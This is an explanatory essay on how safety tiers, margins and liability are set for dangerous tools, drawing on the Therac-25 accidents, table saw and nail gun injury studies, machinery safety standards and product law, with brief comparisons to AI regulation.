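# Dangerous tools and powerful software: how risk tiers and safety margins are set, and whether users or designers should carry the burden of safety

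## What it means to make a dangerous tool safe

Product safety is the body of engineering practice and law that limits how dangerous a tool may be and determines who pays when it injures someone. Engineers, regulators and courts developed these rules for firearms, factory machines and amusement rides over many decades. They are still developing them for artificial intelligence, and they often argue from the older cases. In nearly all of these cases, people dispute how much responsibility for preventing harm belongs to the tool's user and how much to the company that designs it, and most accidents provide evidence for both sides.

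On 21 March 1986, a technician at the East Texas Cancer Center in Tyler, Texas, was setting up a treatment on the Therac-25, a computer-controlled machine that aims a beam of electrons or X-rays at a tumour. Leveson and Turner (1993) reconstructed the accident in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*. The technician typed "x" for X-ray instead of the prescribed "e" for electron, then moved the cursor up, corrected the letter and started the beam. The machine stopped, displayed "Malfunction 54" and reported a dose far below the one she had requested. It often stopped for minor faults, so she pressed "P" to proceed. The patient had felt something like an electric shock and was already getting up from the table when the beam came on again. Later simulations estimated that he received 16,500 to 25,000 rads instead of the prescribed 180, and he died five months later.

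One can say that the user was careless, because she mistyped and then restarted a radiation beam after an error code she did not understand. If carelessness was the problem, the remedy is training, a sterner warning, or a different technician.

The hospital arguably also failed to supervise. The patient lay in a shielded room, and the technician could see and hear him only through a video display and an intercom. That day the display was unplugged and the intercom was broken. On this view, the hospital needed a rule that nobody starts the beam unless both are working, and someone to enforce it.

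Another explanation is that the design allowed it to happen. The machine took about eight seconds to set its magnets, and the software missed corrections that a fast typist finished within that time. One part of the program then moved the hardware into position for electrons while another part kept the beam settings for X-rays, and the program never checked that the two matched. The manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), had also left out hardware interlocks, which physically stop a machine from running unless it is in a safe state. If the design was at fault, the remedy is to put the interlocks back.

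All three accounts are true, but evidence from an older machine, the Therac-20, separates them. Leveson and Turner report that it had the same programming fault. The University of Chicago trained students on one, and its physicist, Frank Borger, noticed that fuses and breakers tripped as often as three times a week whenever a new class started, and then perhaps not again for months. He traced the trips to the odd ways beginners edited their entries. The same fault killed a man in Tyler. In Chicago, where the users were clumsier, it only tripped fuses and breakers, because the Therac-20 had protective circuits, independent of the software, that kept the beam off.

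Training looks even less promising because triggering the fault in Tyler took speed, which came with experience. The hospital's physicist had to practise before he could reproduce the error at will. The technician also had little reason to fear the "P" key. *The Operator Interface*, a sidebar to the same article, includes a memorandum from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices. According to the memorandum, the manual did not explain the malfunction codes, and nothing in the supplied materials indicated that they could mean danger to a patient.

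A software bug is an incomplete explanation for the patient's death. Leveson and Turner object to "human error" as an explanation because nearly every cause of an accident, including a designer's omission, is some human's error. They object almost as strongly to "software error" because there is always another bug. In January 1987, a different one caused a fatal overdose at a hospital in Yakima, Washington. They therefore argue for protection that works whatever the software does.

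### Hazard, risk, tier and margin

A *hazard* is something that can cause harm, such as a spinning blade, a radiation beam, or a computer model's ability to write attack code. *Risk* combines how likely a harm is with how bad it would be. Two machines can have the same hazard but different risks. The Therac-20 and the Therac-25 both contained a beam that could kill, but the Therac-20's circuits made one route to an overdose far less likely.

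A *risk tier* is a class of products, uses or capabilities that must all meet the same safety requirements. The FDA sorts medical devices into such tiers. A maker of medical accelerators ordinarily had to file only a notification showing that the new machine was substantially equivalent in safety and effectiveness to one already on the market. A maker that could not show this needed full approval. The Therac-25 went through on a notification. Comparing a new product with older ones takes little effort and is often sensible, but it can easily miss important changes that are hard to see from outside, such as moving safety functions from circuits into code.

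The *safety margin* is the distance between what is permitted and the point where harm is expected. Suppose a cable breaks at a load of 10 kilonewtons (kN) and the rules let it carry up to 2 kN. Its safety factor is 10 divided by 2, or 5. The 8 kN margin allows for worn strands, sudden jerks and misjudged weights.

A margin is only as good as the knowledge of where the breaking point lies. A cable maker can pull cables until they snap. After an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, in 1985, AECL modified its machines and wrote that the hazard rate had improved by "at least five orders of magnitude", which is a factor of 100,000. When a patient at Yakima developed strange striped burns that December, the staff had this letter in hand, and it was one reason they did not suspect an overdose. They had in fact just seen one. Leveson and Turner count unrealistic risk assessments, and overconfidence in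 them, among the causes of the whole series. (Engineers do have methods for setting numerical safety levels for machines, with stricter demands on the evidence.)

### Designer, operator, user

The three accounts of the Tyler accident blame three different parties. The *designer* decides how the product works, as the manufacturer of a machine or the developer of an AI model does. The *operator* runs the product for others, and may be a park, an employer, a hospital or a company that builds a service on somebody else's AI model. The *user* is the person who handles the tool, rides the ride or types to the chatbot. In Tyler, the designer was AECL, the operator was the cancer center and the user was the technician. Hospitals tend to call the person at the console the operator, and Leveson and Turner do too, but here she is the user.

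Most of the products in arguments about AI involve three parties. A roller coaster has a manufacturer, a park and a rider; a factory press has a maker, an employer and a machinist; many chatbots have a model developer, a company that offers the service and a customer. But someone with a table saw in his garage, or a gun in his bedside drawer, has no employer or park between him and the maker, so whatever the designer leaves undone falls to him. The person harmed may also be none of the three, like the patient in Tyler, who controlled nothing.

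### The hierarchy of controls

*Design-level safety* is protection built into the product, which works whether or not the user is careful. Safety professionals prefer it, and they have a standard ranking that expresses the preference. In CDC's *Hierarchy of Controls*, the version that the US public health agency publishes for workplaces, there are five steps, from most to least preferred:

1. *Elimination* removes the hazard altogether, for instance by changing a process so that it no longer needs a toxic chemical.
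2. *Substitution* replaces the hazard with something safer, such as plant-based printing inks in place of solvent-based ones.
3. *Engineering controls* leave the hazard where it is and keep it away from people, with barriers, guards or ventilation.
4. *Administrative controls* change how people work: training, rest breaks, job rotation, limits on who may enter an area.
5. *Personal protective equipment* is what the worker wears, such as gloves, safety glasses or a respirator.

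The steps are in this order because the upper three work "without significant human interaction", while the lower two need continual effort from workers and supervisors. Protective equipment helps only those who wear it correctly and consistently. A blade guard still works at the end of a double shift, when a tired worker may forget the rule about keeping their hands clear.

This argument is about how people behave, and CDC gives no accident figures to show how large the difference is for any particular tool. CDC also notes that a substitute can bring new risks. Engineering controls cost more at the start but tend to cost less to run, and the best ones prevent users from tampering with them without slowing the work. Elimination and substitution are hardest to introduce once a process is running and may be cheapest during design, so the designer has an opportunity that nobody later in the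 chain will have. Sometimes the hazard can't be eliminated because the tool needs it to work. A radiotherapy beam, for example, has to be strong enough to damage cells in order to treat a tumour.

In practice people often start from the bottom of the hierarchy of controls. The magazine Safety+Health describes an accident at a sampling station. The investigators looked at training, protective equipment and the details of the station, and the magazine asks whether anyone had considered if the worker needed to take the sample at all.

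AECL also began near the bottom. After a second patient received a fatal overdose in Tyler, in April 1986, the company wrote to hospitals telling them to stop using the cursor-up key, remove the key cap and fix the contacts open with electrical tape. This was a physical measure of a sort, but it left the fault in the machine and relied on each hospital to carry it out. The FDA rejected the letter because it described neither the defect nor the hazard and gave no reason for disabling the key. After the fatal Yakima overdose, the agency concluded that the machine posed a significant risk of serious injury even if hospitals followed AECL's interim instructions. It demanded a hardware interlock on the turntable, which moves to a different position for each kind of treatment.

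The final plan of July 1987 included a hardware circuit that shuts off the beam after a single excessive pulse, a sensor for the turntable's position, and a block on the beam when the turntable is in the wrong place. It supplemented the hardware with clearer error messages and corrected manuals. In September 1985, six months before the first Tyler overdose, a consultant hired by the Ontario Cancer Foundation after the Hamilton accident had recommended an independent check on the turntable using such a position sensor.

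### The minimum of product law

Regulators act on the product, while courts mostly decide who pays after an injury. A court can make a company pay on two main grounds. *Negligence* is failing to take as much care as a reasonable person or firm would. Under *strict liability*, the company must pay for harm even if no one proves it was careless.

American product law turned toward strict liability in a case about a home power tool. William Greenman's wife gave him a Shopsmith, a combined saw, drill and lathe, for Christmas in 1955. CALI's *Strict Products Liability* recounts that a piece of wood he was shaping flew out of the machine and struck him on the forehead. Justice Traynor's opinion in *Greenman v. Yuba Power Products, Inc.* (1963) held the manufacturer strictly liable. Under its rule, which the Supreme Court of California repeated in a later case against Ford, a manufacturer is liable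 if it puts a product on the market knowing that people will use it without inspecting it for defects, and a defect then injures someone. The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars whose summaries of the law carry great weight in US courts, soon adopted a similar rule. That rule, reprinted in CALI's *Product Liability Based on Dangerous or Defective Condition*, applies even where the seller "has exercised all possible care".

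Strict liability does not make a company pay for every injury. The product must be defective, and the Institute's 1998 text recognises three kinds of defect. A product has a *manufacturing defect* when it departs from its own intended design, like a single Therac-25 with a badly soldered circuit. It has a *design defect* when a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the foreseeable risks and leaving that alternative out makes the product not reasonably safe. The interlocks on the Therac-20 are the obvious candidate for such an alternative. A *warning defect* is the same failure in instructions or warnings, and a manual that does not explain "Malfunction 54" would be a fair example. (These are illustrations and not verdicts; the lawsuit over the second Yakima overdose ended in a settlement.)

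What an injured person has to prove depends on whether the
 defect is classed as one of manufacturing or design. Tiburicio Ledesma's new Ford pickup lurched and hit two parked cars, and a Texas jury awarded him $215,380 for a manufacturing defect. In 2007 the Texas Supreme Court ordered a new trial because the judge had not told the jurors that a manufacturing defect requires a deviation from Ford's specifications. Without that instruction, they might have found against Ford because of the truck's design, which under Texas law requires proof of a safer alternative. Since the test for a design defect depends on what was foreseeable and reasonable, "strict" liability for a design is much like negligence.

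*Foreseeable misuse* is use the maker did not intend but could reasonably have expected. Operators often typed "x" when they meant "e" because most treatments used X-rays, so a designer could have planned for the mistake. The European Union's new product liability law, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), requires courts to consider a product's "reasonably foreseeable use". The European Commission's earlier draft, in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2022)495*, referred to "use and misuse". The shorter phrase can still cover misuse, because a maker can foresee uses it never intended.

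If the victim was also careless, a court applying *comparative fault* reduces the award by the victim's share of the blame. A person who loses $100,000 and bears 30 percent of the fault collects $70,000. In some US states, victims collect nothing once their share reaches about half. The EU directive also lets courts reduce a maker's liability for the injured person's own fault, but it forbids any reduction because a third party contributed. If such a rule had governed the Tyler case, the broken intercom would not have justified paying the patient less.

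The law can also make a designer pay for an accident whether or not the operator was at fault. In 1979 a malfunctioning robot killed Robert Williams at a Ford plant in Michigan. His widow sued Litton Systems, which had designed and built the system, and a jury awarded $10 million. Litton settled for less and tried to recover the money from Ford. According to Litton, Ford had promised to train its workers well and to keep them out of the robot's storage area unless the lock-out system was on. In *Williams v. Litton Systems, Inc*, Justice Levin (1989) rejected Litton's claim because Michigan's workers' compensation law shields employers from such suits and Ford had never expressly agreed to cover Litton's losses.

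### Why arguments about AI borrow these cases

People who argue about AI compare it to guns, machines and rides because these have long accident records and a settled division of duties, which general-purpose AI has had little time to acquire. *Robots Are Already Killing People* (Schneier and Ottenheimer, 2023) opens with Williams's death, then uses steam boilers, the *Titanic* and aviation to argue that regulation has usually come only after a disaster and need not do so again. The choice of comparison can strongly influence whether users or designers seem responsible for safety, since people expect a gun's owner to handle it responsibly but expect a factory press to have a safety guard.

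A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. An *open-weight model* is one that anyone can download, run and alter because its trained parameters, the numbers that determine how it behaves, are publicly available.

The EU directive counts software as a product, and DataGuidance reports that its introductory text treats developers of AI systems as manufacturers. It will apply to products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. Open-weight models blur the division between designer and user, because anyone who downloads one can retrain it and remove its protections. A user who does this may also count as a manufacturer, since the directive includes anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control and then puts it on the market. But it exempts free and open-source software that is developed or supplied outside any commercial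 activity, so some open-weight models may not be covered.

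## Table saws and nail guns: training compared with a change in design

Table saws and nail guns come closer to a fair test of training against design than the Tyler accident, which nobody can rerun with a better-trained technician or a better machine. Each tool comes in versions that do the same job with different built-in protection, and injuries are common enough for researchers to count.

A table saw has a motor-driven circular blade that sticks up through a flat table. The user pushes the wood into the blade, so their hands move toward it too. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), which sets safety rules for consumer goods, estimates that hospital emergency departments treated 26,500 blade injuries in 2017, of which 2,800 were amputations. The total is about 49,000 when it includes patients who were treated in a doctor's office or clinic or admitted directly to a hospital,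 according to CPSC's *Safety Standard Addressing Blade-Contact Injuries on Table Saws* (2023).

### A saw that detects flesh

In 1999 Stephen Gass developed SawStop, a saw that puts a small electrical signal on its blade. Dry wood does not disturb the signal, but skin touching the blade changes it because the human body can store electric charge. The saw then fires a brake into the blade, and the blade's momentum pulls it below the table. CPSC staff pushed a rubber probe, wired to imitate a human body, into a spinning SawStop blade at 1 metre per second, and the cuts were 1.5 to 2.8 millimetres deep. At that speed the probe travels a millimetre every millisecond, so the saw took at most about three milliseconds to stop cutting.

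The rule that CPSC proposed in 2017 and revised in 2023 would have allowed a cut of no more than 3.5 mm in this test. UL, which writes voluntary safety standards, had placed the line between a simple cut and one that needs serious medical attention at 4 mm below the skin's surface. CPSC subtracted half a millimetre because its probe has no outer layer of skin. The depth limit therefore has no safety margin, and the margin comes from the speed of the test. Gass's own data suggest that a hand in a real accident rarely moves faster than 0.368 metres per second, a little over a third of the test speed, and the cut gets shallower in proportion. If the wood jerks and drags a hand in at more than 1 metre per second, the user may still be seriously injured.

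The rule would have put every table saw in one risk tier, from a $129 portable bench saw to a $5,000 cabinet saw. Injury rates differ by type of saw but don't consistently rise or fall with size. CPSC counts 559 medically treated injuries a year per 100,000 bench saws, 951 for mid-sized contractor saws and 306 for cabinet saws.

An earlier design change, required by the industry's voluntary standard since 2010, is an improved blade guard that users can take off and put back in parts. Emergency departments treated an estimated 30,100 blade injuries in 2010 and 30,000 in 2021, although by 2021 saws with the new guard had replaced many of the old ones. CPSC attributes this to people removing the guard to see the cut better or to make cuts that can't be made with it on. The Power Tool Institute (PTI), the manufacturers' trade group, reviewed 299 accidents and found that more than half of the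 injured users whose saws came with the new guard had taken it off.

CPSC's own study of 2017 injuries seems to contradict this, since it put the risk on older saws at about seven times the risk on saws that met the standard. CPSC gives that figure little weight. The study covered a single year, the guard type was unknown in a fifth of cases, and people who bought newer saws may have been more careful. A sevenfold improvement should also have shown up in the national totals by now.

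### The price of a finger

CPSC estimated that a year's blade injuries cost society $3.97 billion, or about $80,650 per injury. That comes to $3,503 over the working life of one bench saw. CPSC estimated that changing the design would cost $338 to $1,210 per bench saw, including redesign, parts, replacement brakes and the loss to people who would no longer buy a saw at the higher price. Across all types of saw, it estimated a net benefit of $1.28 billion to $2.32 billion a year.

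Those totals assume that the brake would eliminate all the costs of blade injuries, although CPSC assumes 90 percent elsewhere in the same document. At 90 percent, the range drops to roughly $1.1 billion to $2.1 billion. The valuation of pain and suffering, which CPSC bases on jury awards, matters more because it makes up 69 percent of the injury costs. If one counted only medical bills and lost work, and bench saws matched the average, the benefit per bench saw would be about $1,090, well above the low cost estimate but below the high one. I see no good reason to leave pain out when the injury is often a lost finger, but the case for putting the brake on the cheapest saws is less one-sided than the headline figure suggests.

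Woodworkers and manufacturers objected first to the price. CPSC itself expected the cheapest saws to more than double in price, to $400 or more, and sales to fall by 17 to 50 percent. Owners also have to pay $95 for a new cartridge and $30 to $90 for a new blade each time the brake fires. SawStop estimates that the brake fires about once in nine years of use.

The patents strengthened the price objection. Gass and his partners, who stood to profit from a mandatory rule, had petitioned CPSC for one in 2003. When Bosch brought out a competing saw that dropped its blade with a small explosive charge, SawStop accused it of patent infringement, and in January 2017 the US International Trade Commission barred Bosch from importing the saw. The SBA Office of Advocacy, the federal office that speaks for small businesses, warned in its *Comment Letter CPSC Table Saws* (2024) that most if not all small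 saw makers would leave the market. CPSC replied that its rule required a result but not a particular method, that two of the patents had expired, and that a third company, Felder, now had its own system. But Felder sells that system on a saw that costs more than $25,000, which makes it a poor alternative for someone shopping for a bench saw.

Many woodworkers, including some who own a SawStop, also wanted buyers to decide for themselves. The small-business office suggested letting manufacturers sell unprotected saws as long as they also offered a protected model. CPSC answered that tired or distracted people touch the blade without being negligent. Others asked for mandatory training, which CPSC cannot legally require.

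The opponents won in August 2025, when CPSC announced that it was dropping the rule along with several others. Its acting chairman, Peter Feldman, said the agency would not spend resources on rules that "diminish consumer choice". Woodworking Network's *Consumer group blasts FTC for ‘undermining table saw safety standards’* reports that the National Consumers League later objected to a Federal Trade Commission recommendation to roll back the proposed standard. CPSC (2025) formally withdrew the proposal on 29 September and would have to issue a new one to revisit the matter.

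### Osorio's saw

The argument from choice is strongest for a hobbyist who buys his own saw and risks his own fingers. Carlos Osorio, however, worked for a hardwood flooring contractor, who had bought the saw he used, a Ryobi bench model, at Home Depot for $179. In April 2005 Osorio was cutting a board lengthwise when his left hand slipped into the blade. He was not using the blade guard or the rip fence, which guides the wood.

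Osorio sued Ryobi in Massachusetts, and Gass testified for him. Gass said that SawStop would add less than $150 to the price of a saw and that he had shown it to Ryobi in 2000. Ryobi argued that the device would make a small saw heavier, more expensive and less portable, and that wet wood could set it off. The jury awarded Osorio $1.5 million.

The jury also found Osorio 35 percent at fault. Ordinary comparative fault would have cut his award by $525,000, but Ryobi owed the full award because the jury had also found that it broke its implied warranty that the saw was fit for ordinary use. In Massachusetts, such a claim works much like strict liability. Osorio's side argued that users commonly remove the guard and fence, so Ryobi should have designed the saw for users who do.

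Ryobi argued on appeal that Osorio's theory condemned every cheap, light saw on the market. Courts generally refuse to hold a maker liable for selling a whole category of product. One court had ruled, for example, that a Volkswagen microbus need not protect people in a crash as well as a standard car does. In *Osorio v. One World Technologies, Inc*, Judge Torruella (2011) rejected the comparison because Osorio had proposed a safer design and the jury had heard hours of testimony about it. Jurors could weigh the design's cost and bulk against the danger, and Osorio did not have to prove that it paid for itself. Another jury could weigh the same things differently, so a verdict gives a manufacturer much less certainty than a rule that sets a limit in millimetres.

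### Two triggers on a nail gun

A nail gun, usually powered by compressed air, fires only when its trigger and the movable tip at its nose are both pressed. With a *contact trigger*, the order does not matter, so a carpenter can work quickly by holding the trigger and bouncing the nose along a beam, driving a nail at each touch. If the nose bumps his knee while he is holding the trigger, it drives a nail into his knee. With a *sequential trigger*, he must press the nose down before pulling the trigger, so the gun does not fire if he bumps it against his knee while holding the trigger.

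Hester Lipscomb of Duke University and her colleagues studied both triggers, and the effect of training, among union apprentices in St. Louis and southern Illinois. In 2005 two experienced carpenters went into the apprentices' classrooms with an anonymous questionnaire, and 772 apprentices completed it. Lipscomb, Dement and colleagues (2006), in *Nail Gun Injuries in Apprentice Carpenters*, report that 45 percent had already had a nail gun injury. For 529 apprentices the researchers could compare the past year's injuries with the hours each person had spent on each kind of gun. They repeated the survey in the next two years, and Lipscomb, Nolan and colleagues (2008), in *Prevention of Traumatic Nail Gun Injuries in Apprentice Carpenters*, give these rates:

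| Injuries per 10,000 hours of tool use | 2005 | 2006 | 2007 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contact trigger | 3.6 | 2.9 | 2.8 |
| Sequential trigger | 1.6 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| No training | 6.1 | 3.0 | 3.9 |
| Some training | 2.2 | 1.9 | 1.8 |

After adjusting for experience, the researchers found in 2005 that a contact trigger doubled the injury rate and a lack of training nearly tripled it. Training therefore made the bigger difference for an individual apprentice. The hierarchy of controls, by contrast, ranks training well below engineering.

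Across a whole workforce, the benefit also depends on how many people still lack the protection. Let P be the share of tool hours that people spend exposed to a danger, and R the number of times it multiplies the injury rate. Removing the danger would then prevent this share of all injuries:

P(R − 1) / (P(R − 1) + 1)

The apprentices spent 65 percent of their nailing hours on contact triggers, and the unadjusted R was 2.3, so switching triggers would have prevented about 46 percent of injuries. Untrained apprentices accounted for only 18 percent of the hours, with an R of 2.8, so training them would have prevented about 24 percent. Switching triggers would have prevented more injuries because most of these apprentices already had some training. On a site where hardly anyone does, training could prevent more. Lipscomb and colleagues note that employers in much of the country often neglect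 to train their carpenters.

The two measures also work together. The researchers found no significant interaction between them in 2005, so their effects roughly multiply. An untrained apprentice with a contact trigger would have had nearly six times the injury rate (2.0 × 2.9) of a trained one with a sequential trigger. In 2007, apprentices with both school training and hands-on teaching had 1.3 injuries per 10,000 hours, compared with 2.0 for those with hands-on teaching alone, 2.2 for those with school training alone and 3.7 for those with neither.

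The circumstances of the injuries help explain why neither measure is enough. In the 2005 survey, more than half of the injuries with contact triggers involved an accidental discharge, compared with about a quarter of those with sequential triggers. But in three quarters of the sequential-trigger injuries, the nail went through the board or surface, and changing the trigger does not prevent carpenters from holding a hand behind the wood.

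As training and sequential triggers both spread, the overall injury rate fell 31 percent between 2005 and 2007. *Continued progress in the prevention of nail gun injuries among apprentice carpenters* (2010), by the same team, reports that it was down 55 percent by 2008. But nobody assigned apprentices to a trigger or a course at random, and employers who buy safer guns may be more careful in other ways. Injuries that led to medical care or lost work also rose, from 10.3 per 200,000 working hours in 2005 to 16.8 in 2007. The numbers are small and the error ranges overlap, but the fall in total injuries can't be taken as a fall in serious ones.

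The inventors of the sequential trigger filed for a patent in 1972. In 2003 the manufacturers adopted a voluntary standard under which they would ship most large framing nailers with this trigger, but they often put a contact trigger in the same box. In 2007 the apprentices were still doing nearly half their nailing with contact triggers. In *Perspectives of Residential Contractors on Nail Gun Safety* (Lipscomb, Nolan and Patterson, 2010), 55 percent of the contractors who answered a survey blamed injuries on careless workers.

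Like the saw guard, the safer trigger protects only people who leave it in place. SawStop handles this problem better because its detection, which the owner can switch off to cut metal or wet wood, comes back on when the saw restarts.

### Do protected people take more risks?

In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that American car safety rules had done little or nothing to reduce deaths, because drivers who felt safer drove less carefully and put pedestrians in more danger. Economists call this *risk compensation*. If the effect is large enough, it cancels the benefit of a safer design. Several woodworkers made the same argument against the saw rule. They expected people who trusted the brake to become less careful around the blade, and to carry that habit over to tools without a brake.

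CPSC replied that people dread an amputation even when it is unlikely, and that nobody wants even a small cut from a spinning blade. It admitted that it could not predict how users would behave. At the highest estimate of its cost, the brake on a bench saw pays for itself if it prevents 35 percent of the injury costs, counting pain ($1,210 out of $3,503). Careless users would therefore have to undo almost two thirds of the protection before the rule cost more than it saved.

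SawStop reported more than 7,000 activations without a severe injury. This is good evidence that the brake works when a finger touches the blade, but it cannot show whether SawStop owners touch the blade more often than people who use other saws. Counting activations would not answer that question, because wet wood also triggers the brake.

The nail gun surveys are better evidence on this point. They recorded injuries from real work, so their figures already include the effect of any extra carelessness among people using the safer sequential trigger. The contact trigger still carried about twice the risk in all three years. In *Musculoskeletal Concerns Do Not Justify Failure to Use Safer Sequential Trigger*, Lipscomb, Nolan and Patterson put the extra risk at 70 percent, based on a later survey of apprentices from 2010 to 2013. If carpenters were less careful with a sequential trigger, that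 offset only part of its benefit.

Peltzman also worried about bystanders, and the injury rates by trigger leave out injuries that a co-worker caused. In the 2005 survey, which covered those separately, a co-worker was using the gun in 12 percent of the injuries with contact triggers and 14 percent of those with sequential triggers, so there is little sign that the safer trigger shifted the danger to co-workers.

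## Factory machinery: tiers and margins set by calculation

CPSC's proposed saw rule would have set one limit, in millimetres, for every table saw. Factory machines, such as bottling lines and metal presses, vary too much for a single limit, so their designers mostly follow international standards for working out how reliable the protection against each hazard has to be. ISO 12100, from the International Organization for Standardization, sets out the general method. ISO 13849 covers the parts of a machine's control system that keep people safe. IEC 61508, from the International Electrotechnical Commission, covers electronic safety systems in any industry.

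### Design first, then guards, then instructions

Under ISO 12100, the designer reduces risk in three steps. The first is *inherently safe design*, which removes or reduces a hazard, for instance by limiting the force of a moving part so that it cannot break a bone. The second is *safeguarding*, using guards, light curtains and controls that stop the machine. The third is *information for use*, such as manuals, warning signs and signals. In an earlier edition of the standard, ISO (2003) justified this order by experience, explaining that features of the machine itself tend to stay effective, while even well-designed safeguards "may fail or be violated" and information "may not be followed".

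All three steps are the designer's job. As Keyence's *3-step Method* explains, ISO 12100 lists the machine user's measures separately, and in the standard "user" includes the employer. Those measures include training and protective equipment, so a designer cannot offer them in place of a guard. IFA (2017), a handbook from the German accident insurers' safety institute, accepts the manual and other information for use as a way of reducing risk only in exceptional cases, where technical protection would not be economically reasonable.

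IFA illustrates the method with a guillotine that cuts stacks of paper. A worker lines up the stack by hand, a clamping bar comes down hard enough to break bones, and a hydraulic knife makes the cut. Safe design can do little here, because a weaker knife would not cut and the worker has to reach under the knife. The designer can still close off the other sides of the machine and link the bar to the knife so that the bar covers the blade whenever the blade is at rest. This protects workers against cuts from the resting blade without electronics.

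The moving knife needs safeguards. A two-hand control keeps both of the worker's hands on buttons while the knife falls, and a light curtain stops the cut if anyone else reaches in.

### From three questions to a letter

Those safeguards depend on sensors, circuits and valves, all of which can fail. ISO 13849 grades how reliable they must be by *performance level*, from a, the lowest, to e. For each safety function the designer answers three questions:

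- Would the injury normally heal, or would it be irreversible, such as a lost finger or a death?
- Does someone reach into the danger zone more than once every 15 minutes, or spend more than a twentieth of the operating time there?
- Could the person get out of the way?

The standard's decision tree starts at level a. An irreversible injury raises the required level by two letters, and frequent or long exposure and almost no chance of escape raise it by one each. The guillotine can amputate a hand, the worker reaches under the knife in every cycle, and the knife falls too fast to dodge, so its safety functions need level e. A slow machine that could only bruise the mechanic who sets it up once a year needs level a.

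Each letter stands for a range of failure rates. A level e function may fail dangerously at most about once in 10 million hours, which is 5,000 years for a machine that runs 2,000 hours a year. At level a, the limit is once in 10,000 hours, or five years. These are failures of the protection, and an accident also requires someone to have a hand in the danger area at the time.

The worker's skill has little influence on the letter. DGUV's *Fourth edition of EN ISO 13849-1* (2023), a guide from the same German insurers, lists five factors for judging whether a person could escape. The designer can assume that escape is scarcely possible if the hazard arises too fast, is hard to notice, or leaves no room to move away. The other two factors, an unskilled workforce and a complicated machine, count only in combination with another factor. Experienced workers therefore do not lower the requirement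 for a fast blade. The 2023 edition also requires designers to minimise people's motives for defeating a safety function, since such motives were the problem with the removable saw guards.

A designer may lower the result by one letter if the dangerous event is unlikely, and since 2023 has had to document the reasons. Accidents on paper guillotines are rare, but IFA does not allow the reduction for them, because the guillotines with the good record already have level e protection. Their record is evidence that level e is enough, but it can't be used to estimate how many people would lose hands at level d.

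### Working out a safety integrity level

IEC 61508 has four *safety integrity levels*, or SILs, and each step up divides the permitted chance of failure by ten. The table takes its ranges from Lundteigen and Rausand's teaching slides, *Chapter 2. Concepts and Requirements*, and its comparison to the performance levels from IFA.

| SIL | If needed at most once a year: chance of failing when needed | If needed more often: one dangerous failure per | Performance level |
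|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 100,000 to 1 million hours | b and c |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 million to 10 million hours | d |
| 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 10 million to 100 million hours | e |
| 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 100 million to 1 billion hours | none |

Suppose an industrial mixer overheats dangerously once every two years, or 0.5 times a year, and a cut-off has to shut it down each time. Suppose also that the tolerable rate of accidents is 0.0001 a year, or one in 10,000 years. Dividing the tolerable rate by the rate of demands gives the highest permitted chance that the cut-off fails:

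0.0001 / 0.5 = 0.0002

The cut-off may fail at most 2 times in 10,000 demands, which puts it in SIL 3. (ISO 13849 applies only where the need for protection arises more than once a year, so the mixer falls under IEC 61508.)

The same arithmetic can estimate how much a worker's attention reduces risk. If an alarm replaced the cut-off, a worker would have to hear it and switch the mixer off. Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), notes that engineers typically assume a 1 in 10 chance that the person fails to act correctly, even in a well-designed system. The mixer would then have 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 accidents a year, or one every 20 years, which is 500 times the tolerable rate. On this assumption, an attentive worker reduces risk tenfold, which only just reaches the bottom of SIL 1, while the mixer needs a 5,000-fold reduction.

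The designer's figure still depends on the employer testing the device, because a device that is rarely needed can be broken for months without anyone noticing. For a simple device whose faults show up only in tests, the average chance that it is broken is about half the failure rate multiplied by the time between tests. A cut-off that fails once in 100 years and is tested yearly has a chance of 0.01 × 1 / 2 = 0.005, which is 25 times too high for the mixer. The same device would meet the target if it were tested every two weeks, but an employer who skips the tests can undo most of what the designer achieved.

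A designer could also get a lower SIL by claiming that the mixer hardly ever overheats. HSE's guidance limits this for machines that rely on an ordinary control system to stay safe. A designer who claims that such a system fails less than once in 100,000 hours, about 11 years, must treat it as a safety system too.

### Where the tolerable rate comes from

The mixer's SIL depends on the figure of 0.0001, which engineers cannot calculate because it expresses how much risk people are prepared to accept. The best-known British answer, HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), divides yearly risks of death into three bands. A risk above 1 in 1,000 is unacceptable for workers, as is a risk above 1 in 10,000 for members of the public who have it imposed on them. A risk below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable for both groups. Between these levels, a risk is tolerable as long as the company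 has made it as low as reasonably practicable.

"Reasonably practicable" means that a company must adopt a safety measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to its benefit. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, since withdrawn, covered major chemical sites and valued preventing one death at about £1.65 million in 2008 prices. It mentioned a suggestion that companies close to the upper limit should spend up to ten times the benefit. A measure expected to save 0.2 lives would be worth £330,000, and such a company might have to pay up to £3.3 million for it.

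The mixer example applies HSE's entire limit for the public to one hazard. If the same neighbour faces ten such hazards, each can have only a tenth of the limit, or 0.00001 a year. The cut-off may then fail only 2 times in 100,000 demands, which is SIL 4. IFA notes that SIL 4 is unknown in machinery, so the designer would have to make overheating rarer or add a second, independent protection.

Other adjustments make the target easier to meet. In an exercise in The Safety Critical Systems Handbook's *Answers to Examples*, only one failure in ten leads to a death, so the tolerable rate of failures is ten times the tolerable rate of deaths. Such adjustments leave a lot of room for interpretation, and unsurprisingly Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues, in *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*, criticise how industry uses HSE's figures.

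HSE calls the figures guidelines and admits that the upper limits "rarely bite". In 1999/2000 the yearly death rate was 1 in 21,438 in construction and 1 in 12,984 in farming, forestry and fishing (excluding sea fishing), far below the limit of 1 in 1,000. Good practice constrains companies more, because HSE expects them to take the recognised precautions whatever their own risk estimates show. If good practice requires a guard on moving parts, companies must fit one however briefly the machine runs.

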